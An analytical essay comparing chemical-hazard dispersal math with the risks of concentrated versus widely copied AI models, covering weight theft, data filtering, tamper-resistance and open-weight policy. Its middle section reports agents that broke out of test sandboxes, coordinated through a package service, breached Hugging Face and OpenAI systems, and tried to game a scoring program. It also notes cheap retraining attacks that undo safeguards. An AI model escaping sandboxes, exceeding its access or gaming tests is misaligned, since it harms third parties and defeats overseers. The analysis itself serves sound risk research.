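harm = *k* × *Q*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *k* is the harm from releasing one tonne, and *a* sets how fast harm grows with quantity. Doubling the release doubles the harm if *a* is 1, and more than doubles it if *a* is above 1. A site that has *p*<sub>1</sub> accidents a year, each releasing its whole stock of *Q* tonnes, causes an expected harm of *p*<sub>1</sub> × *k* × *Q*<sup>*a*</sup> a year.

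Now suppose the owner divides the stock equally among *n* sites, each with *p*<sub>n</sub> accidents a year. One accident releases only *Q*/*n*, but there are *n* places where it can happen:

expected harm = *n* × *p*<sub>n</sub> × *k* × (*Q*/*n*)<sup>*a*</sup> = *p*<sub>n</sub> × *k* × *Q*<sup>*a*</sup> × *n*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

This is lower than the single site's expected harm only if

*p*<sub>n</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub> < *n*<sup>*a*−1</sup>

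With *a* = 1.5 and ten sites, the limit is 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2. Each small site could have accidents three times as often as the large one, and splitting the stock would still help slightly. With *a* = 1, the limit is 1, so splitting makes matters worse if each small site has accidents any more often than the large one. With *a* below 1, splitting helps only if each small site is safer than the large one.

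Accident records suggest that *a* is often 1 or less. Najjar (2007), in *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities*, analysed 101 fires and explosions for which the mass of material was known. Deaths per tonne fell as the mass rose, roughly in proportion to mass<sup>−0.68</sup>. Multiplying by the mass gives

deaths = 2.22 × mass<sup>0.32</sup>

By this formula, an accident with 100 tonnes kills about 10 people and one with 10 tonnes kills about 5. Ten accidents at the small sites would therefore kill almost five times as many people as one at the large site.

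For toxic gases, Najjar cites work by Marshall, who used records from the two world wars and found that deaths per tonne stayed the same whatever the quantity. The figure was 0.5 for chlorine and 12.5 for methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984.

Geometry helps explain why *a* can be below 1 for explosions. The distance at which a blast can kill grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so the area in which it can kill grows with mass<sup>2/3</sup>. If people are spread evenly over that area, deaths also grow with mass<sup>2/3</sup>.

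| Basis for the exponent | *a* | Limit on *p*<sub>n</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub> with ten sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption for illustration | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Marshall's figures for toxic gases | 1 | 1 |
| Blast over an evenly spread population | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Najjar's fires and explosions | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Najjar's exponent is probably too low. Small accidents tend to enter the records only when somebody dies, which makes small quantities look deadlier than they are. Najjar also fitted the formula to averages for groups of accidents, so the close fit hides a lot of variation. The formula gives about 36 deaths for the 6,000 tonnes in the 1984 Mexico City fire, which killed 650 people because the plant stood in a crowded district.

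Accidents may also become more frequent when a stock is split. If the number of inspectors stays the same and there are ten times as many sites, each site gets a tenth as many visits. A small site may also be unable to afford a safety engineer, but its equipment may be simpler, with less to go wrong.

### The largest possible accident

Expected harm is an average, and two arrangements with the same average can have very different worst cases. One site where an accident would kill 100 people has the same expected deaths as ten sites where an accident would kill 10, if all eleven have accidents equally often. The worst single accident would kill 100 people in the first arrangement and 10 in the second.

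Engineers show this difference with an FN curve. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve gives the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least that many people. A regulator can then draw a limit line that the curve should stay below:

limit on *F* = *C* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup>

*Safety Standards*, a text from the Dutch university TU Delft, defines *C* as the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and *α* as the slope of the line. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is 1, and 100 times rarer if it is 2. The teaching text *Flood risk evaluation* gives the Dutch criterion for a single industrial installation as *C* = 10<sup>−3</sup> and *α* = 2, and attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to accidents with many deaths.

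The table applies the Dutch criterion to two hypothetical arrangements. Each small site has accidents ten times as often as the large one.

| | One large site | Ten small sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per accident | 100 | 10 |
| Accidents per site | 1 in a million years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Limit per site | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Result | Fails | Each site just passes |
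| Expected deaths per year, all sites together | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The criterion applies to each installation separately, so the ten small sites pass even though they kill ten times as many people on average. Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also looks at risk to groups of people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* accepts an "approximate risk integral" as one way for an operator to show that this risk is low enough.

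Public aversion to big accidents can also justify an exponent of 1.5. Suppose a government counts harm as deaths<sup>1.5</sup>, so that one accident with 100 deaths is about three times as bad as ten accidents with 10 each. If chlorine deaths are proportional to the quantity released, *a* is then 1.5, and splitting the chlorine among ten sites is worthwhile if accidents at each site are less than 3.2 times as frequent as at the single large one. The exponent here is a judgement about what matters, though it can have practical grounds, since one very large accident may overwhelm hospitals that could have treated the victims of several small ones.

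### Deliveries, small reactors and chlorine made on site

In *A New Spin on Safety*, Dennis Hendershot considers a plant that replaces a 50,000-gallon tank with a 5,000-gallon one. The largest possible spill falls by a factor of ten, but if the plant uses as much of the material as before, it will probably receive it in frequent truckloads instead of occasional rail cars. Workers then have to connect and disconnect hoses more often, which creates more chances for a leak.

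Hendershot's second example is a plant that can buy chlorine in one 90-ton rail car or in 90 one-ton cylinders. People in a town a couple of miles away are safer with the cylinders, since even the complete failure of one probably wouldn't affect them. But the workers, who could be hurt by even a small leak, are safer with the rail car because they have to connect it only once instead of 90 times.

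The exponent *a* in the formula is different for the townspeople and the workers. Going from one ton to 90 raises the harm to the town from almost nothing to possibly many deaths, so *a* is very high over that range. For a worker standing beside the valve, a small leak may be nearly as dangerous as a large one, so *a* is close to zero. An average over both groups would hide that one gains and the other loses. Hendershot argues that engineers can calculate the risks, but that weighing them against each other is a value judgement.

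Small equipment can also fail faster. Hendershot compares two ways of running a nitration, a reaction that gives off a lot of heat. One uses a 20-cubic-metre tank that workers fill gradually, and the other uses a half-cubic-metre continuous reactor. An explosion in the small reactor would do less damage because it holds less material. But if the supply of organic material stopped while the nitric acid kept flowing, the small reactor's contents would become unstable in about three minutes. The same fault would take longer to become dangerous in the large tank, so operators would have more time to notice it.

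Extra truckloads also raise the risk for people who live along the route, as the chemical engineer Daniel Crowl points out in Safety+Health's *Inherently Safer Design*. He mentions "risk-shifting issues" among the limits of inherently safer design. The plant's owner doesn't bear most of that risk. *Rail Transportation of Toxic Inhalation Hazards*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, similarly argues that the price of shipping chlorine and ammonia by train doesn't adequately reflect the danger. An owner who compares only the plant's own costs may therefore choose a smaller tank than would be safest overall.

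A worst-case chlorine release can kill far more people than a typical one. In January 2005, two trains collided at Graniteville, South Carolina, and released 11,500 gallons of chlorine, killing nine people and sending 529 to seek treatment, according to *Train wrecks prompt chemical terror warning*. That much liquid chlorine weighs about 60 tonnes, for which Marshall's average gives 30 deaths. *Preventing Catastrophic Chemical Attacks*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that an attack on one 90-ton tank car in a city could kill 100,000 people, while Marshall's average gives about 40 deaths for the same car.

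The estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, partly because an accident can happen anywhere along the route, while an attacker can wait until the train reaches a city. Averages from past accidents are a poor guide to what a person could do on purpose.

Some plants can avoid the choice between large tanks and frequent deliveries by making chlorine on site. A water-treatment works can pass an electric current through salt water to make a weak bleach solution and use it soon afterwards, so it no longer needs to store chlorine gas or have it delivered. The process gives off flammable hydrogen, which the operators have to vent safely.

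A factory that needs chlorine itself can install similar but larger equipment. That ends deliveries by train, but every such factory then has to handle a toxic gas and run complicated machinery. The benefit comes mainly from reducing the total amount of chlorine in tanks and on railways, so dividing the same total among more tanks doesn't provide it.

### Perrow's case for dispersal

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument for breaking up dangerous concentrations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly connected, that small failures will occasionally spread and bring down the whole system. According to American Scientist's summary, his 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe* attributes the size of the damage to concentrations of hazardous energy (including toxic and explosive substances), of people living nearby,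 and of economic and political power.

In *The Next Catastrophe*, a review of Perrow's book of the same name, Stockton (2007) describes Perrow's remedy of shrinking the targets. Perrow wanted chemical plants to hold smaller stocks, and rail shipments to carry less chlorine and avoid big cities. He argued that this would limit the damage from storms, industrial accidents and terrorism, so nobody would have to predict which was coming.

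Moving a train away from a city lowers *k* in the formula because fewer people are close enough to breathe the gas. This helps whatever the exponent is, unless the detour is so long that accidents become much more frequent. Smaller shipments reduce the worst case, but if chlorine deaths are proportional to quantity, splitting a load reduces expected deaths only if each shipment also becomes less likely to leak. Smaller shipments also require more of the connections that worry Hendershot's workers. Perrow's case for them is therefore strongest if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters.

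Dispersal also works only if the sites don't fail together. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) argued that grouping the reactors had multiplied the danger, and that the authorities could have greatly reduced it at modest economic cost by making the company spread them out. But spreading them along the same low coast might not have been enough, because one tsunami could have flooded several sites.

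Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, proposed modular design as the solution, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others. His example was the nineteenth-century American textile industry. New England had huge integrated mills that were efficient but vulnerable to fires, floods and slumps. The Philadelphia area had many small firms, and when one failed, its workers moved to another nearby. Perrow thought that society should give up dangerous systems that it couldn't divide in this way, including existing nuclear power plants.

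Perrow learned from software that things in many places can still be a single target. Millions of people in different buildings may use the same operating system, and a flaw in it exposes all of them. According to Stockton, Perrow considered the dominance of Microsoft Windows the main source of the internet's vulnerability. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008) expanded on how faulty code in tightly integrated software could allow attacks on critical systems.

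### Why copies of a model are different

When an owner divides a tank of chlorine among ten sites, each site gets a tenth. When ten people download a model, each gets the whole model. The harm that one copy can do stays the same as *n* grows, which is what the formula gives for *a* = 0. Dispersal then lowers expected harm only if

*p*<sub>n</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub> < 1 / *n*

With 1,000 copies, each would have to fail less than a thousandth as often as the original.

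This version is right for failures that any copy can have on its own, such as an agent that deletes a company's files. It exaggerates the effect on misuse, because adding copies doesn't add people who want to misuse them. If 100 people want to write fraudulent e-mails and each picks a copy at random, the number who can be expected to succeed depends on how well the average copy is guarded, not on whether there is one copy or 1,000.

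A person with bad intentions won't pick at random, though. If each copy has a probability *p* of lacking working safeguards, and the copies fail independently, the probability that at least one is unguarded is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Copies | Chance that at least one is unguarded, with *p* = 0.001 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If 99.9% of operators are careful, there is still a better than even chance that at least one of 1,000 copies is unguarded, and a determined misuser who can find that copy can use it. For popular open-weight models, finding one takes only a search for "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face. A chlorine thief would also choose the worst-guarded site but would get only the chlorine stored there, whereas a single copy of a model gives the misuser the whole model.

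The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but they often share flaws. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every other copy with the same weights and no extra filter. If either all 1,000 copies have a flaw or none do, the chance that at least one is unguarded falls from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number of failures is still one, but a shared flaw makes all 1,000 copies fail at once, as Perrow feared with Windows.

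A shared flaw is also harder to fix in private copies than on the developer's service, because an owner who likes the flaw can decline the fix.

None of this matters for a harm that requires a capability no small model has, because running more copies separately doesn't add the capability. A long cyberattack may be one example, since there is no good evidence yet that a model small enough for a laptop can carry one out unaided. But the number of attempts does matter if a model succeeds rarely. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 independent attempts give the same 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are easy on a private machine, although the user also needs a way to tell which ones worked.

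Moving from one frontier model to many small ones can still reduce the damage from each misuse, because the small models are less capable. The reduction would be just as large if all the small models ran on one company's servers.

### Theft, error and the attack on Hugging Face

A developer that keeps its best model private has few places to guard, but a thief who gets in once can take everything. Stolen weights are worse than stolen chlorine because the original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and because the thief can make more copies. A theft therefore turns a concentrated model into a dispersed one, and no one can reverse it. Requiring several companies to hold models of similar ability wouldn't help, since thieves could choose the company with the weakest security.

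Mistakes by a single operator can also do a lot of damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It had given the models fewer safeguards than its public services have, to find out what they could do. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

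Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or other agents. But the sandboxes could all reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages, and the agents used it as a message board.

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, another agent made Artifactory send a request to the internet on its behalf.
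- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the service out. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, which erased the message board, and the agents set up a new one the same day.
- On 10 July, an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of them.
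- From 13 to 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the following day.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. Their aim was to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says its version of the scoring program never made the check the agents were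 guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing.

The sandboxes were meant to be modules in Perrow's sense, so that a failure in one would stay there. But Artifactory connected them all, so one agent's discovery quickly became available to the others. The incident probably wasn't a "normal accident". Perrow reserved that term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but OpenAI missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. One team had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant.

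The attack also complicates the claim that the number of copies doesn't matter when a single copy lacks a capability. OpenAI thinks the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. Small models could conceivably do the same, but these agents were copies of a very capable model that used enormous amounts of computing. Few people with a private server could run even 1,200 agents for days.

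Central control failed for more than two months before it worked. OpenAI then stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights, delayed other training and tightened access to model weights in general. If 1,000 organisations had held copies of that model, no one could have withdrawn it from all of them. OpenAI says in a heading of its technical report that the safeguards on its public services would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement, made afterwards, but it suggests that concentration was less of a problem than running such a model without the usual safeguards.

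People run small models on many separate machines, but distribution is more concentrated because many of them download the files from Hugging Face. Somebody with write access to a popular account there could replace a model with a tampered version, and everyone who downloaded the model after that would get the tampered version.

Limits on customers' access to frontier models would not have prevented the attack, because the main model involved was never available to customers. If such limits push customers to small models, the developer still trains and tests its most capable systems on its own network. The risk from many small sites then adds to the risk from the developer's network, unless losing customers leaves the developer with less money to build such systems. Limits on training or internal testing could reduce the danger from these systems directly. OpenAI expects many models from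 other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the open-source models without the kind of monitoring that eventually detected the attack.

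## Controls that can reach small, widely copied models

Developers can leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it, but no known safeguard holds for long against a determined person who has the weights. Once copies are on private machines, others can still only make the copies harder to find or block a later step needed to cause harm, such as a bank transfer or an order for DNA.

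### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the closest AI equivalent of Kletz's smaller tank. But it has to happen before training, so it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data on 6.9-billion-parameter language models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these words to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of them and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

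The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Such tests are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

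To undo the filtering, the researchers trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models given the best safeguards available after training. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs only about $50 in rented computing. Good data may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset used in the attack, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, but say nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

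A filtered model can also use information missing from its training data if that information is in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues placed a relevant paper's abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Someone running a model on a laptop could do the same with a folder of papers, although anyone able to find the right papers may not need much help from the model.

Results from other developers are mixed. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut a model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, so a model 15 points above chance would fall to about 10 points above it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,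 2026) cites research that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and notes that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences.

Filtering looks even weaker for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins significantly worse only in the two largest models, at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Most of that loss was in the retrovirus family, and predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. Further training on the missing proteins restored the 3-billion-parameter model's general ability to model viral sequences for $47 to $79. The two smallest models recovered by the first check, after less than 15 cents' worth of computing at the same rates. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't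 face the data problem that protects language models. These results are relevant to Evo 2, whose training data also excluded viruses.

Filtering training data probably can't stop the misuse that small models are already good at. O'Brien and colleagues compare their results with experiments on toxic text, where models that had seen less of it were sometimes easier to trick. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Writing a fraudulent e-mail doesn't require rare facts, and hacking is difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders learn much of the same material.

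*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a government could also use these filters to keep historical events or unwelcome opinions out of a model. Because the method isn't limited to information about weapons, protection against this misuse has to come from developers publishing what they removed and why.

Some newer methods remove knowledge more selectively. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens from training data preserves more useful knowledge than removing whole documents. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models of up to 5 billion parameters that store subjects such as virology in separate modules. A developer could publish the model without the virology module and offer the full version only to vetted customers on its own service.

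### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Other methods try to make a finished model forget harmful knowledge or to stop it from using that knowledge. Circuit breaking, for example, retrains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activity. Unlike filtering, it stopped the model in O'Brien and colleagues' tests from using a dangerous abstract even when the abstract contained the answer. But ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles soon removed the protection, so a company that adapted such a model to its own documents might accidentally do the same. None of the defences tested, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

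Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the methods, the best ones withstand several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The stronger methods also tend to damage a model's fluency or general knowledge. The claims are hard to compare because tests differ, so *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of attack.

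Suppressing the knowledge throughout training seems to work better than removing it at the end. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, which increased the number of steps by about 2%. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

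| Method, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The twentyfold improvement over filtering is impressive, and the model lost little general ability, though it got somewhat worse at biology. But the barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. Training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 40 seconds on one data-centre chip at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume. The suppressed model remained weaker at answering medical questions after several times as much training, so predicting medical text well does not guarantee knowledge of medicine. This may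 partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were tested with factual questions, appeared to resist retraining for so much longer.

### Testing before the weights go out

Before releasing a model, a developer can retrain it for a harmful purpose to see how capable it becomes, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has reported such a test. Testing only the ordinary version rewards superficial safeguards, because a model can pass by refusing harmful requests even if it would stop refusing soon after someone retrained it.

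Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't undo a mistake by withdrawing it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading that model over 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first offer a model through their own service and watch for unexpected uses before letting people download it. This delays the full release by some months, and the developer has to pay to run the service.

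Passing the test shows only that the testers failed to make the model do harm. Outsiders have unlimited time to find better data or methods, and a small model that is harmless alone may do more when given search tools. The publishers of thousands of modified copies also lack the money to test them, and some don't want to.

### Limits on who can use a teacher

A frontier developer can hide its model's reasoning, cap requests and close accounts that seem to be collecting training data. The best evidence that these controls work is Zhipu's reported switch from Fable to a weaker teacher model.

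People copying a model can easily get around caps on requests by using many accounts. Spread over 3,500 accounts, roughly the number in the Alibaba case, the 800,000 samples used to train R1's distilled models come to about 230 requests per account. With a cap of 100 requests a day, the operators would finish in two and a half days. A cap of 10 would delay them for over three weeks, but it would be useless to a programmer who sends that many in a morning. Hiding the model's reasoning also hurts honest customers, who can no longer check how it reached an answer.

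These limits don't apply to open-weight teachers. But distillation can also help with safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept in which researchers distilled models on filtered data, so the students never acquired the unwanted ability. Those students had at most 500 million parameters and were tested with only 500 steps of retraining.

### Repositories, hosts and app stores

Most people get open models from a few websites, which can delete files, hide them from searches or ask users to identify themselves. The main difficulty is acting quickly enough. According to Puri, people downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and mirror sites appeared after the original repository was gone.

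The number of models is another difficulty. By August 2025, developers had shared about 338,000 derivatives of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, according to figures in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). If a basic refusal test took ten minutes on a chip that rents for $4 an hour, testing all of them would cost about $225,000, which a large repository could afford. Retraining each one to see what it could be made to do would cost about $17 million, at $50 apiece. Casper and colleagues say that sites such as Hugging Face struggle even to find and remove models that break their existing rules.

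A repository could save effort by tracing which models descend from which. Researchers have done this by comparing weights alone, so a site might recognise a deleted model that somebody uploads again under a new name. Some developers also hide an identifying mark in the weights. Marks that the software adds to the text as a model generates it are less useful, because a user who runs the software can turn them off.

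Deleting modified models has a drawback, since many people use them for fiction or security research. It helps by making the models less convenient to get, which may deter casual users but will hardly hinder professional criminals.

Third-party hosts can do more than repositories because they receive the requests. A law could require them to filter and log requests whatever the size of the model, but customers could move to a foreign host or run the model on their own machines. App stores could require filters in chat apps and refuse to list apps that undress people in photographs. An app might still fetch a different model after approval, and laptop owners can run models without using an app store.

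### Triggers in law

A compute limit low enough to stop small-model misuse would also catch ordinary work. The table below compares two of Puri's campaigns with his five legitimate uses of AI. The ranges for the two text campaigns are based on his assumptions about their length and the size of the models. They assume two operations per parameter per token and leave out his extra margins for error.

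| Activity | Trillions of operations |
| --- | --- |
| E-mail fraud against one company | 1,000–750,000 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000–600,000 |
| Call-centre transcription, one day | 10–100 |
| Screening a company's e-mail for fraud, one day | 100–1,000 |
| Object recognition in a car, four hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

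A limit low enough to stop the smallest fraud would clearly spare only the call centre. It would also block the program that screens e-mails for fraud, which needs about 10,000 trillion operations. Puri's figure seems to put screening below the limit, but only because it mistakenly counts 800,000 tokens instead of the 10 million that 1,000 employees would receive in 100 e-mails of 100 tokens each.

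Puri prefers triggers based on what a model can do, such as persuade people, deceive them or help with an attack. Unlike a compute threshold, an ability threshold stays just as relevant when training becomes more efficient. But a regulator would need expert staff to keep the tests current, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. The tests would also have to cover retrained versions, for the same reason that tests before release do. Small developers might struggle to pay for testing, so a sensible rule might require it of whoever trained the original model and exempt those who only adapt it.

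A general duty of care would need no trigger, just as the United States duty for hazardous chemicals applies to any quantity. Anyone who published or hosted a model would have to look for foreseeable dangers and take reasonable steps against them. AI Frontiers objects that legislators, agencies and courts already disagree widely about what reasonable care means, and that this uncertainty is worse for open developers because they can't control copies of their models. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by listing steps that count as reasonable, such as filtering the data and publishing the results of a retraining test. Neither a duty of care nor a law with a trigger does much about people who publish models anonymously from another country.

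### After the model has done its work

Some harms require a further step that someone other than the attacker controls. The attackers who robbed Ubiquiti impersonated employees and asked colleagues to transfer money. Requiring staff to phone a known number before paying a new account could have stopped them, whether a person or a model wrote the emails.

Fraud checks on payments annoy honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly stops one honest payment in 1,000. Each day it would stop 90 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments. Criminals can also persuade a victim to confirm a stopped payment, and a persuasive model would help them do that.

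For biology, the equivalent step is the order for DNA. A supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Screening matters more now that undoing a protein model's filter costs less than $100. It can fail if a design does the same job as a listed sequence but looks different, or if the buyer splits the order among several companies. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer will look for one that doesn't. Puri recommends also identifying and protecting the materials and datasets an attacker would need, which would also make filtered language models harder to retrain.

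With software flaws, the aim is to install repairs before attackers can use them. If half the remaining users update every *h* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is

exposed share = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Suppose attackers need three days to turn a published fix into a working exploit. If the number of users without the fix halves every week, 74% of users are still exposed after three days, compared with 12.5% if it halves every day. Automatic updates can achieve the daily rate for browsers, but hospitals and factories often can't restart equipment at short notice, and some old devices will never receive a fix.

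AI can help defenders at this stage, for example by repairing code or recognising cloned voices. Puri doubts that it helps equally everywhere, since designing a pathogen could be much easier than making a vaccine and giving it to a whole population. Many firms also lack the money or staff to use defensive tools. Fake nudes involve no payment or delivery to intercept, and a social network can remove the picture only after somebody has seen it.

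### Whether open models should stay behind the frontier

Some people would hold back the most capable open models for a period, so that defenders see a new ability before everyone can download it. Barnett considers it decisive that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. Governments may not recognise the point of no return beforehand, so Barnett wants them to act before they are certain. The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that someone could modify into dangerous ones. A developer would therefore have to show that a model stays harmless after skilled people have tried to retrain it, and evidence that the published version refuses harmful requests wouldn't be enough.

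The AI Frontiers essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They would have to show that a risk is unacceptable and that less burdensome measures can't reduce it, and to state how confident their estimates are as well as how bad the harm could be. The essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents AI from a few companies and nobody outside them can inspect it. It adds that defenders could no longer run the best models on their own confidential data. It does accept independent tests before release, with the results shared with government institutes, and a documented decision to publish.

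Later events in cyber security have undermined its August 2025 claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign a few weeks later, and by October 2026 an open-weight model had written working exploits for Firefox. The demand for evidence is more persuasive in biology, where most tests measure knowledge or advice rather than what a person can make with it.

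A holding period would change little for small models, because even the best open models already trail the frontier by months without any rule, and small ones usually trail by more. For large models, the benefit depends on how defenders use the delay. A government could measure this by counting how many serious flaws defenders repair during the delay and how many flaws attackers exploit once similar open models appear. Both sides could accept such a count as evidence. The American start-ups that opposed an outright ban on foreign models in July 2026 asked for targeted safeguards instead, Constantin reported.

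A 2025 proposal would have governments require large laboratories to publish small models that are distilled from their biggest private models and trained in a similar way. Outside researchers could look for flaws in the small models and test safety methods on them without access to the frontier models themselves. The laboratories could reuse data and equipment they already have. Supporters say that methods developed on small models carry over well to the largest.

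The experiments on filtering suggest more caution. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression took five times as much text to undo in their largest model as in their smallest. A researcher with only the small protein models would have concluded that filtering barely changed predictions about viral mutations. The mandate would also add well-made distilled models to those that anyone can run at home. A laboratory could reduce that risk by filtering the counterpart's training data and the teacher's answers, but researchers would then have a less faithful copy to study.
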